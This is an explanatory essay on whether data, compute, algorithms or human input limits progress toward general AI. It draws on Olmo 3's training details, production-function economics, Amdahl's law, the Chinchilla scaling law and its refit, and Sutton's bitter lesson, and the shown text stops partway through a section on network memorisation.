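# Which Component of AI Systems Limits Progress Towards General Intelligence?

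## What is an AI system made from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across the whole range of mental work rather than at one task. Researchers disagree about the definition, and at least as much about what stands in the way. Much of the second disagreement is about the components of AI systems. Nearly every leading system of the 2020s is made from the same few: a neural network and the methods that train it, a large body of data, a lot of computation on specialised chips, and the work of the people who write, choose, grade and design. Some researchers think one component is in short supply and limits how much the others can contribute. Others think the shortage moves from one component to another, or that more of one can make up for less of another.

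### One model from start to use

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they build them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field prepared with help from over 100 experts. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the training text, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in building it. The model is much smaller than the leading commercial models, but it went through broadly the same stages.

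The larger version of Olmo 3 is a neural network with 32 billion parameters. A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the results and passes the new list to the next layer. The parameters are adjustable, and before training they are random, so the output is noise. Olmo 3 uses the transformer design, introduced in 2017, as do most current language models. The transformer's characteristic part, attention, lets the calculation for each word use the earlier words most relevant to it. The untrained network is purely a product of design, meaning algorithms and the people who devised them.

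Another component is data. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used rules about length, language, repetition and spam to remove 84.6% of these, then removed duplicates in three rounds, which cut the remaining 39 billion or so to 9.7 billion. Adding academic papers, computer code and mathematical text brought the pool to about 9.3 trillion tokens, from which they drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion. Web pages made up 76% of the mix, academic documents 14%, code 7% and Wikipedia 0.04%.

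In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the error, and for a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. The training algorithm averages the loss over a batch of text (8 million tokens in this case), works out which small change to each of the 32 billion parameters would lower it, and makes all the changes at once. It then repeats this with the next batch. The run covered 5.5 trillion tokens in somewhat under 700,000 rounds. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next in it.

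Researchers count the calculation in FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer. A common rule of thumb for networks of this type is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. About two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. For Olmo 3 that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, so they used about a hundred times as much. Olmo 3's main run took nine and a half days on 512 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) and another 35 days on 1,024.

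Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The team then trained this model in two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and worked answers, and averaged the resulting parameters. This stage used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, but it raised the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 69.7. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A last stage of base training, with many long documents, increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, but lowered the mathematics average to 61.4.

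Post-training then turns the base model into something that people can use. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the first stage was still next-token prediction, but on demonstrations, which were about 2.25 million prompts with the intermediate reasoning and a good answer written out. The second stage used preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. An algorithm raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers, a checking program or another model graded them, and the algorithm made the well-graded ones more likely. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model scored 66.2 after the demonstrations, 70.7 after the preference pairs and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Another 21 days of reinforcement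 learning on 224 GPUs raised the score to 78.1.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining mix. Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate the answers it trains on. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that generating answers took 87% of the energy used in preference training and reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that adjust the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for them.

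Running the finished model, which is called inference, normally leaves its parameters fixed. Each new token takes one pass through the network, at about two FLOP per parameter, so Olmo 3 needs around 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 10,000 tokens. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which uses extra compute to get better results on hard problems. Developers also combine models with other software, such as web search, memory and filters, and use feedback from users to improve later versions.

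Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter run at $2.75 million, for 56 days on up to 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each. That excludes development work. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole model family, 82% of which went to development, which covered failed runs, comparisons of data recipes and searches for good settings. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs take 10–23% of research compute at three major AI companies.

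### Ways of dividing the whole

The best-known division comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for policymakers by Ben Buchanan, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The triad is data, algorithms and computing power: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan wrote that computer scientists had long divided machine learning this way. His worked example was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for which engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 does not fit the division perfectly, because Buchanan describes its algorithm as having 175 billion learned parameters, which are useless until data and computing power have set them.

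Bengio and colleagues call the same three components the drivers of progress and give a growth rate for each. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given performance has shrunk by that factor each year.

These three growth rates are not independent. The number of tokens, D, is a factor in C ≈ 6 × N × D, so data growth is part of compute growth. If compute rises fivefold and data 2.5-fold, the formula allows the number of parameters to double. (This is rough, since the rates come from different studies and many recent networks use only some of their parameters for each token.) The rate for algorithms is measured in compute saved. It is also very uncertain, and compounding magnifies the uncertainty. Five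 years at twofold gives a factor of 32, and five years at sixfold gives nearly 7,800. Compute growth also compounds. Bengio and colleagues mention both 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold growth by 2030, which correspond to three and five years at the fivefold rate.

The triad leaves out people. It made sense for Buchanan to stress that modern systems learn from data, because he was contrasting them with earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote human knowledge into the machine by hand. He cites Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with much advance input from grandmasters. Other lists include people. CSET's *Reports* page names talent, data and computational power among the foundations of AI, with talent in place of the triad's algorithms. Bengio and colleagues list compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress, but data, specialised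 labour and compute as the resources a developer must acquire. They do not comment on the difference, but a company can hire people who may find new algorithms, whereas it cannot buy algorithms that have not been found yet.

Human input, if counted as a fourth component, includes researchers, the annotators who write demonstrations and rate answers, the engineers who decide what to reward, and, on a broad definition, everyone whose writing ended up in the training text. Bengio and colleagues write that post-training needs only moderate compute but a lot of labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the labour required.

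Another approach divides AI systems by mental abilities, such as perception, reasoning, memory, planning and learning from experience, instead of by inputs. This suits actual systems because their abilities are uneven. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still miscounted objects in pictures and lost track of long tasks. Researchers have since built tests that score such abilities separately. The drawback is that developers can know which ability is weak without knowing why. A model that miscounts objects may have had too few suitable pictures, too little training or the wrong sort of network, and a developer who wants to fix it has to work out which of these inputs is responsible.

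### Where the components overlap

The inputs to an AI system are hard to separate. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, sorted 9.7 billion web documents by quality. The sorted collection is data, but producing it took an algorithm, in this case a small classifier, and the compute to run it on every document. The team trained the classifier on examples of good and bad text. The good examples included explanations that people had written on a Reddit forum, conversations between real users and a chatbot, and dialogues that chatbots had produced on their own. The bad examples came from a sample of ordinary web text. The standard of quality therefore rests partly on human judgement and partly on the output of earlier AI systems, which were also made using data, compute and human input.

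The team used more compute to decide how much data to take from each source. It trained many tiny networks, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens per network, varying the proportions of the sources. It then tested the networks, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the proportions, and chose the mix with the best predicted result, subject to a limit on repeating the same text. The final data mix therefore depended on both compute and people's choice of tests.

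The demonstrations are a harder case because, although many of the prompts came from people, two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote a large part of the answers. A third, GPT-4.1, helped to generate the tests used to filter out faulty code. Morrison and colleagues report that generating training data took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, in addition to the 8.34 million hours of training and development. Developers who lack human demonstrations can therefore replace some of the work of paid annotators with more compute and networks that somebody else trained.

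Whether an improvement counts as better data, more compute or a better algorithm depends on how those categories are defined. Bengio and colleagues define an algorithmic advance as one that gets more performance from the same compute. A better filter for training data quality does this without changing the network or how it trains, so it is an algorithmic gain by their definition and a data gain by an equally reasonable one. Software that keeps chips busy is similarly hard to classify. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter pretraining ran at about 41% of the chips' theoretical speed. Code that raised this figure would get more FLOP from the same chips, which is more compute if compute is measured in FLOP but a better algorithm if it is measured in chips. The categories are still useful because chips, text and researchers come from different sources and run short for different reasons. But a claim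 that algorithms account for half of progress, for example, depends on which improvements are counted as algorithmic.

### What "general" means

General intelligence needs to be defined as carefully as the inputs to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its breadth, as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Existing systems meet this definition, and most people would not equate it with AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead uses economic usefulness, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued for measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets.

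The same model can seem to lack different things depending on the aim. If the aim is breadth, gaps tend to appear where training material is thin. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, which suggests a shortage of data. If the aim is economic usefulness, reliable work over days or weeks matters more, and so do realistic practice tasks, feedback from people who know the job, and enough chips to run the system at scale.

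By Chollet's standard, the limit seems to be the network and its training method instead. A person reading 250 words a minute without a pause would need about 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text. Adding more text might well raise the model's scores, but a system that needs more practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent by this standard. Researchers with different goals can therefore accept the same measurements and still name different components as the limiting one.

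## What does it mean to call one component the bottleneck?

Even researchers who agree on what general intelligence is can disagree about the bottleneck, because they use the word for different claims. Calling a component the bottleneck can mean that AI could not work without it, that it contributed most to past progress, that more of it would help most now, or that it is the hardest to get more of. The claim about what would help most now is closest to the literal meaning, since a bottle's narrow neck limits how fast liquid pours out, and widening the body would not speed it up.

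### Four claims in one word

We cannot identify the bottleneck by asking which component is necessary, because all of them are. An untrained network, for instance, is useless no matter how many chips it runs on.

For the large language models of 2020 to 2022, the other three claims were true of different components. Compute had probably contributed most to progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for language models grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000. But Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that those models most needed more training data. Data was not especially hard to get. Most of the models were trained on about 300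 billion tokens, and Hoffmann's team at the AI laboratory DeepMind had more text than that. Compute was harder to increase, since developers often had a fixed budget and could train a model of that size only once. A better kind of network was arguably the hardest to get, since somebody had to discover it first, and GPT-3 and DeepMind's models all still used the transformer.

### How inputs combine

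Whether a shortage of one component blocks progress depends on how well the others can make up for it. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

The strictest is the minimum rule, or Leontief function. Suppose that each experiment in a laboratory takes two researchers and 100 GPUs. Then

experiments = min(researchers / 2, GPUs / 100)

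With 10 researchers and 800 GPUs, the laboratory can run five experiments at once. Another 1,000 GPUs would not let it run any more, but two more researchers would let it run a sixth. Agricultural scientists call the same rule Liebig's law of the minimum, by which the scarcest nutrient determines how much a crop grows.

The Cobb–Douglas function is more forgiving. For two inputs, X and Z, it gives an output of

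Y = X^a × Z^(1−a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, then 1% more X raises output by about 0.3%, however much or little Z there is. A shortage of Z makes output low, but enough X can always make up for it. The same function shows why an input's past contribution is a poor guide to its present value. Suppose X has grown a thousandfold and Z tenfold. X has then multiplied output by 7.9 and Z by only 5.0, yet 1% more Z would now raise output by 0.7%, more than twice as much as 1% more X.

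Both functions are special cases of one with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [a × X^ρ + (1−a) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5 and X becomes 10% cheaper relative to Z, a buyer who wants the most output for the money will raise the ratio of X to Z by about 5%. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the formula becomes the minimum rule. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and the output is their weighted average. The table shows the output for a = 0.5 with 4 units of Z and a growing amount of X.

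| Function | σ | X = 16 | X = 32 | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CES with ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 8 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 8 | 11.3 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 10 | 18 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of Z puts a ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5, doubling X from 16 to 32 adds 11% to output, and no increase from 16, however large, can add more than 25%. At σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling, so a shortage of Z may slow progress but cannot stop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others. The value of σ for AI research is largely unknown, and the one attempt the paper cites to estimate it for research labour and compute was inconclusive.

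### Marginal returns and Amdahl's law

The marginal return on an input is the extra output from a little more of it, with everything else unchanged. Which input has the higher return depends on whether "a little more" means one more unit, 1% more or another dollar's worth. In the Cobb–Douglas row of the table, with 16 units of X and 4 of Z, one more unit of Z raises output from 8 to 8.9, while one more unit of X raises it to only 8.2. Counted in units, Z is the scarcer input. But 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5%. And if a unit of Z costs four times as much as a unit of X, an extra dollar spent on either input raises output by the same amount. A claim that more of one component would help most is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the increase is measured in units, percentages or dollars.

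For work done in steps, there is a simple rule about how much it helps to improve one of them. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the computer spends its time on that part. If a step takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that a research project takes ten days, of which eight go on writing code and two on waiting for a training run. An AI assistant that writes code ten times as fast cuts the eight days to 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the training run would still take two days, so the speedup can never exceed fivefold.

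Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI that improves its own algorithms. Suppose training needs two processes and total compute is the sum of what each uses, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Apart from a constant factor, this is the σ = 0.5 case. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, then A is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in A₂ alone raises A to 0.91, and A cannot exceed 1 however much A₂ improves. If AI is good at improving only one process, progress would therefore speed up and then stall, unless AI also begins to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues also note that some algorithms have limited room for improvement. Code that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

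Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, so it can underestimate the possible speedup. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on larger problems. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort may similarly choose projects that need a lot of code and few training runs, which raises p and therefore the ceiling on the speedup.

### Was GPT-3 short of data?

Scaling laws can quantify bottlenecks in real models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law in parameters, tokens or compute "when not bottlenecked by the other two". In a power law, each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same percentage, which was about 5% for parameters. Returns diminished if either parameters or data stayed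 fixed while the other grew.

Kaplan's team also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years were broadly in line with this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

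Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the training algorithm adjusts the model at each point in the run. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of the same length for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite also attributes the disagreement to the small size of the earlier models and the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

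Hoffmann's team summarised its results in what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in ordinary text cannot always be predicted with certainty. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite number of tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

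For GPT-3, the parameter term is 406.4 / (175 billion)^0.34, or about 0.06, and the data term is 410.7 / (300 billion)^0.28, or about 0.25. An infinitely large network trained on the same tokens would have had a loss only 0.06 lower. Doubling the parameters would have lowered the loss by 0.013 and doubling the tokens by 0.044, and either change would have doubled the compute. By this formula, GPT-3 was clearly short of data.

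The formula is for training that uses each token about once, so adding tokens means both more text and more rounds of correction, and the data term cannot separate the two. Hoffmann's team called models that were "short of data" in this sense undertrained, which is a better description than saying that the world had run out of text.

To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Model size and data were not the only differences, because Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm and stored its parameters more precisely. The team also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Still, the smaller model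 did better on almost every task, which would be surprising if parameters had been the scarcer input.

### How far the verdict depends on the fit

By the same formula, Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.08 and its data term is 0.16. This gap looks too wide for a model that Hoffmann's team designed to balance the two inputs.

The explanation was an error in the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the ratio Chinchilla used and with the original paper's other two methods. Part of the original error came from rounding β from 0.2849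 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting software, which stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this.

The table compares the two sets of constants. The last column divides the gain from 1% more data by the gain from 1% more parameters. Either increase requires about 1% more compute, by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, so a value of 1 means the developer has split the compute optimally between data and parameters.

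| Model | Constants | Parameter term | Data term | Gain from data ÷ gain from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.251 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.3 |
| Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.97 |

GPT-3 is short of data with both sets of constants, but Chinchilla is short only with the printed ones. Small changes in the exponents also have a large effect on how much data would be enough. A network the size of GPT-3 reaches balance at about 3 trillion tokens with the new constants and about 23 trillion with the printed ones. Restoring the printed exponents to four decimal places reduces the latter figure to about 14 trillion.

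The formula itself may be wrong too. Because it adds the two terms, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two sets of training runs, one with 404 combinations of model size and data and the other with 134. They found that increasing both inputs together mostly lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They raise the two terms jointly to a power,

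L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. Letting k vary cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the compute used for leading models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 100 between the two formulas. Videau's team found that its own formula tracked measured ratios more closely, but the largest runs in its own set used around 10²² FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest training runs use.

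The two formulas give more similar results for how well parameters and data can replace each other. If α and β are equal, the combinations of N and D that give equal loss match those of a CES function with σ = 1/(1 + α), whatever the value of k. With exponents near 0.35, as in the refit of the Chinchilla law, σ is about 0.74. At that value, adding parameters can make up for only a limited shortage of data.

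Even with the right formula, forecasts for larger scales are uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu's team had reconstructed. For each set, they searched for other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread comes from software that does not find the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. A measured imbalance as large as GPT-3's is fairly safe evidence of a shortage, especially since the Gopher comparison supports it.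 A smaller imbalance, or a forecast for a model hundreds of times larger, may depend more on the choice of fit than on the model.

### Why the bottleneck moves

Suppose a developer finds that the last million dollars it spent on chips did three times as much good as the last million it spent on data. It should move money from data to chips, which lowers the return on chips and raises the return on data, until the two returns are equal. Cunningham and colleagues show algebraically that when a given output is produced at the lowest cost, each input's marginal return is proportional to its price. An extra dollar then does equally well whichever input it buys, so no purchasable input stands out as the bottleneck for a developer that spends optimally.

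One input can still give a larger percentage gain than another without being a better use of money. Under the same conditions, and if doubling every input doubles the output, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. A company that spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on staff would get a 0.7% gain from 1% more compute and a 0.3% gain from 1% more staff. But the extra compute would cost 0.7% of the budget and the extra staff 0.3%, so the company has no reason to prefer compute.

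Real developers make mistakes, and spending then reflects what they believe about the returns. If they used Kaplan's rule to plan models like Gopher, they were minimising loss with the wrong formula, and the resulting shortage of data was a planning error that cost nothing extra in compute to fix. Other imbalances are deliberate. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Olmo 3 had about 170 tokens per parameter. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its data term would be 0.05 and its parameter term 0.11, the reverse of GPT-3's imbalance. (This is only a rough guide, because Olmo 3 had different data and a newer network.)

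Relieving one bottleneck can also make another component the bottleneck. In the ten-day project, waiting for the training run took up 20% of the time without the AI assistant and 71% with it, although the run was no slower. Similarly, by the re-estimated formula, if GPT-3's training data had grown about tenfold, 1% more parameters would have helped as much as 1% more data. With even more data, adding parameters would have helped more. A study that correctly identifies the bottleneck in the models it examined can therefore be wrong about the next ones, which developers may have built in response to the study.

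A bottleneck is more likely to last when money cannot quickly remove it. Chip factories take years to build, skilled researchers take years to train, and some discoveries may be impossible to buy. The Chinchilla formula cannot be used to detect a shortage of ideas, because its only variables are parameters and tokens, and its constants combine the effects of network design and training method. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that future training methods should aim to raise the exponents α and β, so that each added parameter or token improves the model more. If that is possible, the algorithm could still be the main limit on a model whose parameters and data are perfectly balanced.

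## What does each component explain?

A component can explain much of how AI became capable without being what limits it now, as with compute in the language models of 2020 to 2022. People who argue about the bottleneck still tend to reason that whatever made AI systems capable so far will make them more capable in future. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the component explains.

### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

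Someone who asks why an AI system is intelligent may want to know why it has broad abilities when most earlier programs could do only one thing. They may instead want to know why it can write code but miscounts objects in a picture, why such systems appeared in the early 2020s and not in the 1990s, or why one company's model outperforms another's.

These questions can have different answers even for the same model. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute, so compute cannot explain the win. But nobody built either model in 2005, in large part because much less compute was available then. Neither fact helps explain why models know more about American culture than Ethiopian culture, which is more likely due to the data.

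The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test for explanations in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing it would change the outcome while everything else that separately affects the outcome is held fixed. A barometer falls before a storm, but its reading does not explain the storm as air pressure does, because pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. The test suits AI because developers can make many of these changes, for instance by training the same network on different data.

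Every component passes Woodward's test when the question is why a system has any abilities at all, so the narrower questions are better for telling the components apart.

### Compute and the bitter lesson

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation eventually win by a large margin. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov relied on a massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, except that programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal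 tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and shapes specified by researchers.

Sutton argues that researchers usually treat the available computation as fixed because it changes little during a single project. Adding human knowledge is then the quickest way to improve a program. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Suppose that built-in knowledge helps a program as much as ten times the compute would, and that the price of computation halves every two years. A general method without that knowledge would catch up in under seven years and keep improving, while the specialised program may have become too complicated to benefit much from faster machines.

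This explains the timing well. On 1975 computers, Deep Blue's search would have been far too shallow to beat a world champion. It explains less completely why some methods beat others. The losing researchers also had access to cheaper chips, but the winners had an algorithm that could make use of them. Sutton acknowledges this when he writes that the breakthroughs came once "a means was found to put [computation] to good use". He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, but he does not explain why some learning methods scale better than others. The vision networks he praises also still have some human-designed structure, including convolution, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image.

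Sutton's evidence is also historical, so other things changed along with compute. He notes that deep learning improved speech recognition by using more computation "together with learning on huge training sets". Nobody knows how the field would have developed with cheap chips but small datasets, or with large datasets but expensive chips.

Compute is an even weaker explanation for differences between systems of the same period. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the site he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's later model, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Ranking these models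 by pretraining compute alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Compute could still have mattered, because pretraining is only one use of it.

### Do models trained on the same data converge?

Sutton wrote about methods and barely mentioned data, whereas James Betker (2023) argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that the dataset determines a model's behaviour. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he wrote that, given enough parameters and training time, pretty much every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". For example, image generators of quite different designs produced the same images. In his view, the network, its settings and the training algorithm only affect how efficiently training uses compute to approximate the dataset.

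We should expect some convergence because a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies in the data. Two networks that reached this minimum would give the same probabilities for the same text, however different they were inside. In the Chinchilla formula, the parameter and data terms are both zero at this minimum, leaving only E.

Real models stop short of that point, and how far short depends partly on the network. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins publicly tracking AI model efficiency* (2020), the transformer surpassed an earlier Google design, seq2seq, with 61 times less compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who stayed with the older design would need about two and a half years to make up the difference. The network can therefore explain why one developer gets ahead, even if both designs would eventually reach the same result.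 Two models with equal loss on the training data may also behave differently when given a prompt unlike anything in that data.

Betker published no measurements with his claim, but an older experiment with small image classifiers provides an indirect test. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and tested them on new photographs. They also trained the same networks on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "ship". The table shows the results for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

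| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 10.61% |

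When trained on the same photographs with the true labels, all four networks classified 100% of them correctly, but their accuracy on new photographs ranged from 51% to 86%. Size does not account for the gap, because the plain network with three hidden layers had slightly more parameters than Inception and did far worse. The likely reason is convolution. A convolutional network detects a pattern the same way everywhere in a picture, so it does not have to learn separately what a cat's ear looks like in each corner.

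Taken literally, Betker's claim is false for these networks. The test is not entirely fair to him, though, because he was writing about large generative models, and many different rules can fit a training set of 50,000 photographs. The network's design therefore has a lot of influence over which rule it learns. A larger dataset rules out more of them. Training several model recipes on each of several large text datasets, as researchers have since done, is a more informative test. On the evidence here, data explains well which abilities a model has, and the network matters more when data is limited or when the question is how soon a model reaches a given level.

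### Networks that can memorise anything

Zhang and colleagues used the random labels in the table to investigate why neural networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples outside their training set.

The traditional explanation relied on limited capacity, where capacity is the range of patterns a network can fit. If a learner can represent only simple rules and one of them fits 50,000 examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so the rule will probably work on new examples too. If a learner can fit anything, fitting those examples doesn't show that it will work on new ones, because it would have fitted them even if they contained no pattern.

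Zhang and colleagues found that Inception could reach 100% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR10 training photographs, with no change to the training settings and only a modest increase in training time. It could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger version of Inception memorised random labels with 95.2% accuracy. On new photographs, the networks trained on random CIFAR10 labels did no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy.

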